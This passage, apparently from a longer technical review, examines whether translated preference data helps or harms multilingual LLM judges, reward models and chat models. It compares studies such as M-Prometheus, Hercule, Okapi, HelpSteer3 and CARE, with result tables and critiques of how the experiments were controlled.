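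A model may also assign high probability to a clumsy phrase and still choose the alternative when asked which version sounds more natural. The implicit reward from DPO divides by the reference model's probability, so a preference that existed before training cancels out of the score. These results are consistent with an LLM judge leaning towards familiar wording, but they don't measure a judge's preferences.

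### What people prefer

It would be odd to call a judge biased for choosing the text that most readers prefer, and people don't always prefer human translation. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) re-examined the winning systems from the WMT 2019 machine translation competition. Evaluators read news sentences in context, with the source text, and ranked a Facebook system's output against human translations. German to English had two human translations, the competition's reference and a second one. The table gives the share of sentences on which each evaluator preferred the machine or the human translation. The rest were ties.

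| Evaluator | Machine / reference | Machine / second human version |
|---|---|---|
| Translator 1 | 40% / 39% | 34% / 46% |
| Translator 2 | 46% / 42% | 35% / 57% |
| Non-translator | 59% / 22% | 66% / 19% |

The non-translator, a native English speaker with advanced German, strongly preferred the machine translation to both human translations. The two professionals saw little difference between the machine translation and the reference, but clearly preferred the second human translation to the machine translation. An experiment with only the reference translation would have missed that preference, and a test of LLM judges with only one human translation could miss a similar one.

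One person's preference is weak evidence about readers in general. In the same study, two non-translators who compared English-to-Russian translations preferred the human version, by 45.5% to 35.8%. For English to German, three non-translators slightly preferred the machine version, but the difference could have been due to chance. Toral recommends professional translators for accurate evaluation, but also asks whether their judgement should be decisive when most users of machine translation aren't translators.

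Translation systems have improved greatly since 2019, so a recent comparison is more useful. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare published English translations of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels with AI translations. A pipeline of agents using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translated, reviewed and revised each text. The readers did not see the source text. After reading both versions of a 30-page excerpt, they chose the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When they compared short passages side by side, they chose the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%).

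The readers couldn't reliably tell which version was which. They identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 comparisons, and in 28 they believed the version they preferred was the human one. Preferences also depended heavily on the book. The machine version won 4% of passages in one novel and 88% in another.

English may be unusually easy for machines to translate into. In a follow-up, five readers compared translations of two novels into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, and chose the human version in 103 of 111 passages. Four of the five correctly identified the machine translation. In Polish, for example, the human translator wrote *nekrolog*, "obituary", where the machine had a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". The sample is tiny and some of the readers were researchers or volunteers, but the gap between human and machine translation is far larger than in English.

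Ferstler and colleagues also scored the English passages automatically. An LLM judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the machine translations an average of 0.996 and the human ones 0.920, and its scores had a slightly negative correlation with the readers' choices. The judge seems to favour translated text that people like less, but the translation pipeline had used a modified version of the same scoring method to decide which passages needed revision, so the machine text had already been revised to do well on a similar test. That can't explain why two other automatic metrics also favoured the machine translations. Both assess a translation against its source text, so they may give higher scores for closeness to the source, which the readers never saw.

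### When is a judge's preference an error?

A judge that prefers a version with a factual mistake to one without is wrong, regardless of style. When two versions are equally accurate and differ only in wording, readers have to set the standard. For a chatbot, the most relevant readers are the native speakers who use it, and they normally see its answers without an English original.

A single disagreement with a reader isn't enough. Two readers of the same passage in the literary study chose the same version only 64% of the time. It makes more sense to compare how often the judge and the readers choose the translated version over many pairs. If the judge chooses it in a share S of pairs and readers in a share R, the judge's bias can be written as

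b = log( S / (1 − S) ) − log( R / (1 − R) )

A judge is unbiased on this measure if it chooses translated text as often as readers do, even when both choose it most of the time.

The readers of English novels chose the machine version in 32% of passages. Compared with that rate, the fine-tuned judge's severity of 0.247 would give b = −0.4, a slight bias against machine translation. The readers in the other four languages chose the machine version in only 7% of passages, which would give b = +1.4 for the same judge. With that bias, the judge would pick the machine version about 80% of the time on a pair that split those readers evenly. Neither value is a real estimate, because the judge and the readers compared different texts and severity leaves out pairs on which the judge's choices were inconsistent. But the same severity can indicate a bias in either direction, and Zhang and colleagues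 don't report the reader preferences for their pairs that would show which.

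## Do judges trained on translated comparisons judge worse?

Developers use translated comparisons to train judges as well as chat models. This could make a judge worse because some of the training labels will be wrong, and because fully translated pairs do little to train it to tell natural writing from stiff writing. In the most direct test so far, a judge trained partly on translated data did slightly worse on most measures than one trained partly on in-language data, but the two judges also differed in other ways.

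### One model, three sets of training data

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of one judge, all starting from the open chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained every version on the English data, written by GPT-4, that was used to train an earlier judge, Prometheus 2. Each example has a question, either one answer to score from 1 to 5 or two answers to compare, and feedback that justifies the verdict.

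One version had only this English data. A second added translations of it into French, Portuguese and Chinese by Tower-v2, a strong translation model. The third, in-language version instead added examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written directly in those three languages. Each addition had about 20,000 examples per language, and the feedback was in English in both.

The team then ran five tests. In MM-Eval, the judge picks the better of two answers in up to 18 languages, and most of the text is not translated. Two others are M-RewardBench and its English original, RewardBench. In the literary test, the judge scores translations of book excerpts, and the result is the correlation between its ranking and a human ranking.

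The last test checks whether a judge can improve another model's output. A small Qwen model wrote 30 answers to each of 500 prompts in French, Chinese and Hindi, and the judge picked the best. Llama 3.3 70B then rated the picks to give their win rate against the small model's ordinary answers.

| Test | English only | Translated data added | In-language data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eval (mostly untranslated) | 64.6% | 62.8% | 64.8% |
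| M-RewardBench (translated) | 78.2% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (English) | 77.7% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| Literary translation (correlation) | 0.284 | 0.222 | 0.316 |
| Picking the best answer (win rate) | 61.4% | 66.5% | 68.7% |

The judge trained with translated data beat the in-language judge only on M-RewardBench, the test made of translated comparisons. Compared with English data alone, the translations lowered scores on MM-Eval and literary translation, barely changed them on the two RewardBench tests, and apparently made the judge much better at picking answers.

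That last gain may not be real, because the 61.4% for the English-only judge conflicts with the paper's per-language results. Those show win rates of 64.1% in French, 57.2% in Chinese and 80.2% in Hindi, which average 67.2%. The averages for all the other versions match their per-language results. If 67.2% is right, adding translated data slightly lowered the win rate, and the in-language judge's lead over English-only training was 1.5 points.

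Gaps of that size are hard to trust in this test. Pombal and colleagues also trained a version of the judge with in-language data in Greek and Hindi as well as the first three languages. Its win rate in Hindi was 75.1%, compared with 82.3% for the judge without added Hindi data. Learning from Hindi examples should not make a judge 7 points worse at Hindi, so chance probably plays a large part. The team reports one result per version, without repeated training runs.

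### Which comparisons made the difference

The table shows which categories account for the in-language judge's 2-point lead on MM-Eval. It averages each category over the languages that include it.

| MM-Eval category | Languages | English only | Translated | In-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 7 | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| Reasoning | 11 | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| Linguistics | 6 | 67% | 66% | 62% |
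| Spotting mixed languages | 7 | 66% | 58% | 58% |
| Safety | 10 | 63% | 61% | 80% |

The lead comes entirely from the safety category. In the other four categories, the judge trained on translated data did as well or better. Both kinds of added data made the judge worse at spotting answers that mistakenly switch into another language.

The lack of translated text in MM-Eval can't fully explain the safety result. In Korean, for example, the in-language judge beat the translated-data judge by 83% to 53% on MM-Eval's safety pairs but lost by 75% to 81% on M-RewardBench's translated ones. But the in-language judge also had a larger safety lead on MM-Eval than on RewardBench in English (12 points compared with 3), where neither test contains translations. GPT-4o picked the labelled answer in only 51% of MM-Eval's Korean safety pairs, compared with 85% of M-RewardBench's, so the MM-Eval pairs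 may reward a particular policy on refusals more than an ability to read Korean.

On M-RewardBench, the judge trained with translated data beat the in-language judge on ordinary chat pairs in all 23 languages, averaging 89% to 81%, but lost to it in all 23 on a harder set of chat pairs, averaging 48% to 55%. If familiarity with translated text were the main advantage, it should have helped on both sets. The same trade-off appears in the English original, though it is smaller, at 91% to 87% on ordinary chat and 53% to 55% on hard chat. Some of it therefore comes from what Claude's examples taught the judge about answers in general.

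Literary translation is the test most likely to expose a judge that has learned to ignore stiff phrasing, because stiffness is much of what separates a poor translation of a novel from a good one. On translations from English into Chinese, adding translated data cut the judge's correlation with human rankings from 0.318 to 0.179, while in-language data raised it to 0.378. This fits the idea that a judge learns to disregard translationese when both answers in every training comparison contain it. But in-language data didn't always help. For German books translated into English, it lowered the correlation from 0.207 to 0.125.

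Training on graded translations worked much better. For another version of the judge, Claude wrote five translations of each text, one aimed at each quality score from 1 to 5. That version had a correlation of 0.422 on the literary test and scored 67.5% on MM-Eval, the best results of any version with only one kind of added data. Most of the MM-Eval gain was in spotting mixed languages. However, its win rate at picking answers was only 59.7%. The 7-billion-parameter judge that the team released was trained on both these graded translations and in-language data in five languages, and did slightly better on the literary test (0.435) and MM-Eval (69.7%).

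### What else was different about Claude's data

The translated and in-language data differ in more than translation. GPT-4 wrote the examples that Tower-v2 translated, while Claude wrote the in-language ones. The team chose Claude because its writing in other languages seemed more fluent than that of OpenAI's models. Claude also wrote new questions, while the translated examples repeated material that the judge already had in English. New questions might help a judge in any language.

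No native speakers compared the in-language answers, either. The team told Claude which score each answer should deserve and assumed that an answer written to score 5 was better than one written to score 3. Text that a model writes directly can also contain translationese, as Valentini and colleagues found with Gemini's German. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of synthetic data, and a judge trained on native speakers' preferences might do better or worse than either.

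To isolate the effect of translation, the team could have had Claude write the English examples too, then translated them with Tower-v2. A judge trained on these translations would differ from the in-language judge in fewer ways. Translating Claude's French examples into English and back would isolate translation even better, because the questions and labels would stay the same.

### Hercule's gains from translated data

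An earlier project found that translated data helped a great deal. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) introduced Hercule, a set of judges that score answers in six languages. They used GPT-4o to translate 100,000 of the original Prometheus judge's training examples into each language, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. Human experts checked 100 translated examples per language and found major errors in fewer than 5%.

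Hercule takes a question and an answer in a language such as Telugu, along with a reference answer and scoring instructions in English. The test used 500 prompts. The table shows agreement with the intended scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Judge | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no judge training | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
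| Trained on the English data | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Trained on German translations | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Trained on translations into the test language | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Judges trained on translations into the test language scored on average 0.24 higher than the judge trained on English. Much of this gap comes from Hindi, where the English-trained judge scored 0.08. Without Hindi, the average gap is 0.15, and in German and French it is only 0.06 and 0.04. A judge trained on German translations scored 0.70 in Hindi, so the English-trained judge probably failed there for some reason other than poor Hindi.

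Pombal and colleagues suspect that translated training data worked well here because the test was translated too. The match was unusually close because GPT-4o translated both the training and test answers, although people then checked and corrected the test translations. A judge could have adapted to GPT-4o's phrasing in each language.

Their own results suggest this can't be the whole explanation. M-RewardBench is also translated, and adding translated data raised their judge's accuracy on it by less than a tenth of a point, though the match was looser because Tower-v2 translated the training data and Google Translate translated the test. But Hercule's test also required comparing an answer in one language with a reference answer in another, which the English-trained judge had not been trained to do. Training on translations into any language provides examples of that task. In French, the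 judge trained on Urdu translations scored 0.77, slightly above the 0.75 of the judge trained on French ones.

Doddapaneni and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which three models answered 100 prompts per language directly, without translation, and native speakers scored the answers. Hercule's scores correlated better with the native speakers' than GPT-4o's did in Bengali (0.42 to 0.37), Telugu (0.74 to 0.62) and Urdu (0.78 to 0.67), but worse in Hindi (0.53 to 0.61). A judge trained on translations can therefore score untranslated text reasonably well. The test didn't include the English-trained judge, so it can't show whether translating the training data helped.

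### English originals against their translations

Developers could also skip translation and train on the English comparisons alone. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two options with ordinary reward models. They translated 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese with X-ALMA, an open translation model. They trained a separate reward model on each version, including the English original. Every version had the same content, which removes the main problem with the M-Prometheus comparison.

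The test was RewardBench, translated into the same four languages. The table shows average accuracy over RewardBench's four categories. "Translations" means translations into the language of the test.

| Base model | Training pairs | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | English | 79.3% | 79.0% | 71.6% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Translations | 75.0% | 73.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
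| Qwen2.5 3B | English | 78.1% | 79.0% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Translations | 75.5% | 75.8% | 68.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 80.1% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Translations | 81.0% | 79.1% | 72.7% | 69.6% |

The two smaller models scored 2.6 to 6.0 points higher in every language when trained on English rather than on translations. On the Korean test, for example, the better reward model had trained on no Korean comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage of English almost disappeared, and in Spanish, training on translations gave the higher score.

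For the smaller models, much of English training's lead comes from the reasoning category, which includes mathematics and computer code. Averaged over both models and all four languages, English training led by 4.0 points with that category included and 1.5 points with it excluded. In Chinese, the reward models trained on translations were ahead when reasoning was excluded.

### Damaged data or a weaker language?

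The English lead has two obvious explanations. Translation may have damaged the training pairs, through label flips or garbled text, or the base models may learn better from English, the language they handle best. For example, only 8% of the text used to train the Llama 3 series was multilingual.

Hong and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how far its internal representations of each passage collapsed into a single direction. Training on English changed this measure least from its value in the base model, while training on Korean changed it most, making the languages harder to tell apart. They argue that English training preserves what the base model had already learned about other languages.

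This doesn't rule out translation damage. Only the English pairs weren't translated with X-ALMA, so every non-English reward model was trained on translated data in a weaker language. Noisy pairs might also disturb a model's representations more than clean ones. The team doesn't report checking the translations or having native speakers review the labels.

One result is easier to explain by damage from translation. The Llama reward model trained on Chinese translations got 52.6% of the Chinese reasoning pairs right, close to chance, but 86.6% of the English originals. The base model's weaker Chinese can't fully account for the low Chinese score, because the reward model trained on English got 79.3% of the Chinese pairs right. Training on the translations seems to have taught the model something misleading about Chinese solutions in particular. For instance, X-ALMA may have mangled code or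 formulas in the training pairs, so that correct solutions no longer looked correct.

The lead is smaller in the larger model, which fits either explanation. A larger model is usually better at Korean and Chinese, and it may also be less affected by wrong labels, as Im and Li's larger model was.

To separate the explanations, researchers could translate the English training pairs into Korean and back, then train a reward model on the result. If that model did about as badly as the Korean-trained one, translation damage would be the likely cause. If it did about as well as the one trained on the original English, the language would matter more than translation damage.

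### An advantage on translated chat

Chat pairs in Chinese show the opposite pattern from reasoning, and they are the best evidence that translated training data suits translated tests. With Llama, the reward model trained on Chinese translations scored 68.7% on them, compared with 54.7% for the one trained on English. The larger Qwen model shows that this advantage doesn't depend on training in Chinese:

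| Training pairs for Qwen2.5 7B | Chinese chat | Korean chat | English chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 55.0% | 68.2% | 91.3% |
| Spanish translations | 71.5% | 75.7% | 90.5% |
| Italian translations | 70.9% | 76.3% | 90.8% |
| Korean translations | 73.5% | 72.9% | 89.4% |
| Chinese translations | 67.9% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

Training on Spanish translations helped more with Chinese chat than training on Chinese translations did. A reward model can't learn Chinese manners or idioms from Spanish text, but it could learn to cope with the flattened style that translations into different languages share. Training on the English originals worked best on the original English chat pairs, which lack this style.

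Another possibility is that training in any second language makes a reward model less dependent on English wording. All the non-English tests were translated, so they can't distinguish this from a benefit specific to translated text, but tests using chat pairs written directly in Korean or Chinese would. If the advantage disappeared on those pairs, developers who rely on translated benchmarks would be overrating translated training data.

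Hong and colleagues did test reward models on answers that weren't translated, but only indirectly. They translated 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write four answers to each in the target language, and used a reward model to choose the best and worst for DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Policies trained on the English reward model's choices improved by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. In Spanish, Italian and Korean, they did better than policies trained on the target-language reward model's choices, and in Chinese they did equally well. Translated training's advantage on Chinese chat pairs therefore didn't produce a better Chinese policy, at least as judged by GPT-4o.

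### Newer multilingual judges

The closest later ablation is in *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), which trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, starting from Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. The ablation varied the language of the instructions and scoring rules, and the language in which the judge reasons before its verdict. The answers being judged stayed the same, so the experiment does not directly test the effect of translating them.

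Judges were most accurate with English instructions and English reasoning. They were almost as accurate when GPT-4.1 had translated the instructions into the language of the answers. Judges that reasoned in that language were less accurate, but they improved the most with training and ended up more accurate than untrained models whose instructions and reasoning were both in English. Translating a judge's instructions therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, which fits the general point that translated prompts are less risky than translated answers.

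Anugraha and colleagues also compare their judges with R3, an earlier family of judges that some of the same researchers fine-tuned only on English data. The 14-billion-parameter judge in each family started from Qwen3.

| Test | Qwen3 14B, no judge training | R3 14B (English only) | mR3 14B (72 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench (translated) | 88.5% | 88.1% | 89.2% |
| RewardBench (English) | 89.7% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
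| MM-Eval (mostly untranslated) | 84.3% | 84.0% | 86.1% |
| IndoPref (Indonesian) | 73.2% | 72.7% | 74.1% |

English-only training improved the judge in English but not in other languages, while training on multilingual data improved it over the base model by 0.7 to 1.8 points on every test. The comparison isn't controlled, since the English-only R3 14B trained on 4,000 examples and the multilingual mR3 on 25 times as many. The benefit of multilingual data was slightly larger on MM-Eval and IndoPref than on the translated M-RewardBench, so it doesn't seem to come from the training data resembling translated tests.

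Training on human comparisons in more languages hasn't clearly produced better judges. NVIDIA has two judges with 49 billion parameters, one trained on 22,400 English examples and the other on 40,500 examples in 13 languages, including the human labels in HelpSteer3-Preference. In the same set of tests, the multilingual judge scored 0.8 points higher than the English one on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, but 1.2 points lower on IndoPref.

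The choice of base model makes a bigger difference than any of these changes. When Pombal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same English data, Qwen scored 10 points higher on MM-Eval and 14 points higher on M-RewardBench. Qwen3 14B, with no training as a judge, scores about 20 points higher on MM-Eval than any of their three main versions in 2025. For accuracy on these benchmarks, a developer choosing a judge for Korean would gain more from a better base model than from replacing translated comparisons with in-language ones. Only the literary benchmark closely tests whether a judge can tell natural writing from translationese.

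## Do chat models trained on translated preferences differ from those trained on native speakers' preferences?

They may well differ, but no published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a chat model on translated preferences and another on native speakers' preferences for the same prompts. The nearest comparison comes from a 2025 project on cultural questions, in which a dataset translated into Chinese usually led to better answers than one set of human preferences collected in Chinese, but worse answers than another. The datasets covered such different subjects that translation may have had little to do with either result.

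### Okapi

In *Okapi*, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tuned chat models in 26 languages, starting from the 7-billion-parameter open models BLOOM and LLaMA. They used ChatGPT to translate 158,000 English prompts with answers. For each language, they used 52,000 of these examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each of another 42,000 prompts, and ChatGPT ranked them. They trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining 64,000 prompts to raise the fine-tuned model's reward scores.

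ChatGPT translated the model's answers into English, then ranked the translations for correctness, coherence and naturalness. The reward model trained on the untranslated answers with these rankings. In Telugu, for example, a high rank for naturalness described ChatGPT's English, not the model's Telugu. Translation affected Okapi's labels directly, but affected the answers only through the earlier SFT on translated text.

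The table shows average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, which ChatGPT had also translated. The SFT version trained on all 158,000 examples.

| Test | BLOOM: untuned / SFT / reinforcement learning | LLaMA: untuned / SFT / reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 28.2% / 28.4% / 30.0% | 33.3% / 35.2% / 37.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 36.8% / 37.7% / 39.5% | 46.4% / 47.1% / 49.6% |
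| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 27.1% / 26.6% / 26.9% | 29.8% / 30.1% / 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT in every comparison, by up to 2.5 points. But in the languages with the least data, BLOOM scored only 25.6% on ARC after all the training, and guessing would score about 25%.

Dang and colleagues later pointed out that Okapi's models did worse than massively multilingual models trained only with SFT, and suspected that heavy reliance on translation was the reason. The comparison can't isolate the effect of translation, because the models also differed in base model and training data. Okapi's reinforcement learning changed only the top four layers of each model, which may have limited its effect. Lai and colleagues didn't train a version on answers that people had ranked in the original language, so their results don't measure how much the translated rankings reduced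 performance.

Okapi's developers also had good reasons to translate. ChatGPT was better at English than at Kannada or Nepali, and they worried that it would invent more facts or reason less well if it answered directly in those languages. Translation also gave every language the same content, which made the results easier to compare. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still trains on thousands of Okapi's rankings per language.

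### English or translated pairs for a Finnish model

Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, compared preferences translated into Finnish with their English originals. They used Poro 34B, an open model already trained on 129 billion tokens of Finnish, to translate the data for its own further training. Shmidman and colleagues later used the Dicta-LM base model in the same way for Hebrew. The Finnish study took its preference pairs from HelpSteer2, an English dataset with human ratings, and the translated pairs kept the labels of the English originals.

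Every version started from the same SFT model, trained on English conversations and their Finnish translations. The team then ran DPO on English pairs, Finnish pairs or both. They tested the models on IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain keyword or answering in JSON. DeepL translated the test into Finnish.

| Preference data | Pairs | English test | Finnish test |
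|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| English originals | 7,221 | 43.6% | 36.7% |
| Finnish translations | 6,037 | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| Both | 13,258 | 44.7% | 37.8% |

Training on English preference pairs improved results in Finnish slightly more than training on Finnish pairs did, and training on both worked best. The differences are tiny. The percentages fit a test of 783 instructions, which would mean that the bilingual version followed nine more Finnish instructions than the English-only version and 14 more than the Finnish-only one. The bilingual version was also trained on nearly twice as many pairs as either of the others. A version trained on 13,000 English pairs would have shown whether the gain came from the second language or just from the extra data.

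No person or LLM judge read the answers for quality. An answer in stilted Finnish passes IFEval if it contains the right keyword, so the test can't detect most of the harm that translationese might do. No version was trained on Finnish speakers' preferences either.

*SambaLingo* (2024) found a larger benefit from target-language pairs. It kept the amount of English preference data fixed and varied the amount in Hungarian or Arabic. A Hungarian model trained on one Hungarian pair for every ten English ones won 45% of comparisons against a model trained on equal amounts of both. The equivalent Arabic model won 35%. Using three target-language pairs for every ten English ones barely changed either result. Here too, the models with more target-language pairs had more training data overall.

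The Finnish project's SFT results are a stronger reason to translate some training data. After SFT on English alone, Poro answered Finnish prompts in Finnish only 47% of the time. Adding about 400 translated conversations raised that to 90%. Zosa and colleagues saw little further improvement from adding the other 4,000, so a developer might need only a small translated dataset to get a model to answer in the prompt's language.

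### Holding the content or the amount constant

Two SFT experiments control for more of the differences between datasets, although neither uses preference labels for these comparisons. *CroCo* compares versions of EuroLLM-9B, an open European model, trained on the same 20,000 examples either in English or in translation. On tests of knowledge, reading and grammar in six languages, training on the English originals lowered the average score by about 1.8 points, and training on translations lowered it by about 3.6. The drop was largest in Italian, at 7.6 points with the translated data and 4.7 with the English data.

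The same project also built DPO pairs from EuroLLM's own answers, so the policy never trained on a translated answer. The prompts were either in English or machine-translated. Translated prompts gave a slightly larger average gain (0.9 points compared with 0.4), but only because of Italian. Across the other five languages, English prompts did slightly better. The large losses from SFT did not recur with either set of prompts. Because a reward model compared the answers in the language of the prompt, these pairs test translated prompts, not translated preferences.

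*Kakugo* (2026), which covers low-resource languages, compares two versions of a small model trained on the same number of tokens, one using only translated examples and the other using text machine-generated from a set of topics. The version trained on translations scored higher on reading comprehension (41.6 to 39.8) and translation into English (32.8 to 29.9), but lower on classifying texts by subject (62.2 to 65.6). Neither kind of training text was clearly better, and both versions scored below the model before this training on all three tests.

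### HelpSteer3's multilingual preferences

Wang and colleagues took the prompts for the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared before April 2023. Two of 17 models answered each prompt. Annotators chose the better answer, rated how much better it was and explained their choice in one or two English sentences. They had to mark down answers in the wrong language, and they could search the web but not use a language model. Annotators only had to be fluent, so some may not have been native speakers.

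The multilingual annotators expressed milder preferences than those who rated the English parts of the dataset. Most English pairs had a clear winner, while the multilingual ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, or that the company supplying annotators for the English parts may have trained them to express stronger preferences. Agreement between annotators was also slightly lower, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.90 for English. Both figures overstate agreement, because the team kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and removed pairs on which even those differed widely.

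To test the data, the team trained one reward model on the English parts and another on the multilingual part. They then used each reward model to train Llama 3.3 70B with RLOO, the on-policy method that Dang and colleagues also used.

| Policy | MT Bench (out of 10) | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| With the English reward model | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
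| With the multilingual reward model | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |

English preferences look much better here, but all three tests are in English. The English parts also have four times as many samples, and each policy was trained on the prompts paired with its reward model. Wang and colleagues did not test the policies in the 13 other languages or train a policy on translations of the English pairs. The results do show that multilingual preferences can improve a model's English answers, at least as rated by LLM judges.

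The English reward model was also more biased toward long answers than the multilingual one. On an English test, it picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Translating the English pairs would probably carry over their annotators' preference for long answers, even if the translation were flawless. Comparing those translations with HelpSteer3's multilingual pairs would then partly measure the difference between two groups of annotators.

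### What CARE's annotators preferred

Native speakers may know things that translators and English-speaking annotators don't. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese about customs, famous places, proverbs and daily life. One question is whether it is appropriate in China to call older people by their first names. According to a highly rated answer, this often seems disrespectful, and people use forms of address such as "uncle" or "grandma" instead.

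Students and workers who had lived abroad wrote 646 of the questions, often after searching social media for posts about culture shock. Most of the others came from existing datasets that people had written in the language. Even this dataset includes some questions that the team translated by hand from English collections.

Nine language models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the culture. There were two main annotators for Chinese, two for Arabic and five for Japanese. Another nine speakers each rated a sample of 75 questions, and their scores correlated closely with the originals (0.89 to 0.93), although two people can't represent everyone who speaks Arabic.

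The CARE team paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question and trained four models with DPO, separately for each language. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to 150 new questions per language against human-written answers. Averaged over the four models, the score rose from 5.27 to 5.75 in Chinese, from 3.84 to 4.29 in Arabic and from 3.46 to 3.68 in Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 3.78 to 4.89 in Chinese. Mistral 7B hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese, and the team suspects that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preferences can help.

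### Translated pairs against two human datasets

The same project also trained the four models on other preference data, including machine translations of UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, another English dataset. It also used the Chinese and Japanese parts of HelpSteer3, a general dataset of human preferences. The Chinese results are the most useful because the datasets were similar in size, with between 1,100 and 2,000 pairs each.

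| Chat model | Before training | Translated UltraFeedback | Translated OpenOrca | HelpSteer3 | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.26 | 6.13 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.43 | 7.00 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.16 | 3.26 | 3.28 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.61 |

CARE gave the best result for three of the four models. But translated UltraFeedback beat HelpSteer3 for three of the four, and training on HelpSteer3 made three models worse. This suggests that human labels on untranslated answers are not enough to produce better answers to these questions.

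In Arabic, translated UltraFeedback raised the four models' average score to 4.18, a gain about three quarters as large as CARE's. For Llama 3.1, it did very slightly better than CARE. The translated UltraFeedback set had about 2,000 pairs, while CARE had 644 training questions in Arabic.

Translated data did worse in Japanese. Training on nearly 13,000 translated OpenOrca pairs lowered the average score from 3.46 to 3.25, while training on about 200 pairs from HelpSteer3 left it almost unchanged at 3.42. OpenOrca's labels are unusually crude because they always rank GPT-4's answer above Llama's, so some of them would have been wrong even before translation.

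Small differences in these scores may be due to chance. If the scores for individual questions have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an average over 150 questions has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The gap between translated UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3 is smaller than this margin for Gemma and Mistral, but larger for Qwen and Llama.

The datasets also differ in nearly everything that could affect the outcome:

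| | Translated UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 in Chinese | CARE in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | General requests, translated from English | General requests from ChatGPT users | Questions about Chinese and foreign cultures |
| Answers | Model answers, translated from English | From pairs of models, untranslated | From nine models, untranslated |
| Labels | GPT-4's ratings of the English | Fluent annotators' view of overall quality | Native speakers' ratings of cultural fit |

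CARE has an advantage because its training and test questions came from the same collection. The team also ran a smaller experiment that changed only which cultures the training questions covered, keeping the annotators, language and number of pairs the same. Llama's score rose from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic. Differences of that size between two datasets could therefore come from their subject matter alone.

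UltraFeedback may have had a different advantage because GPT-4 provided its labels and GPT-4o, which may share some of GPT-4's preferences, judged the test. The human-written reference answers should have limited this effect.

The choice of data made little difference on tests of general knowledge. Llama 3.1 scored 57.1% in Arabic after training on the two translated datasets and 56.5% after training on CARE. In Chinese, it scored 55.5% and 55.2%, respectively. The CARE-trained model scored slightly higher only in Japanese, with 30.2% against 28.4% for a version trained on translated OpenOrca alone.

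Back-translating CARE's Chinese answers while keeping their original ratings would isolate the effect of translation. Having native speakers relabel the back-translated answers would then show whether wrong labels or translated wording did more harm.

### MENLO's human raters

LLM judges scored the chat models trained with HelpSteer3 and CARE, but such judges can misjudge what training achieved. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) compared one LLM judge's verdict with that of human raters. Its dataset contains 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, including separate European and South American forms of Spanish and Portuguese. Native speakers from each region rated the answers for fluency, tone, local tone or local accuracy. One prompt asks how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering.

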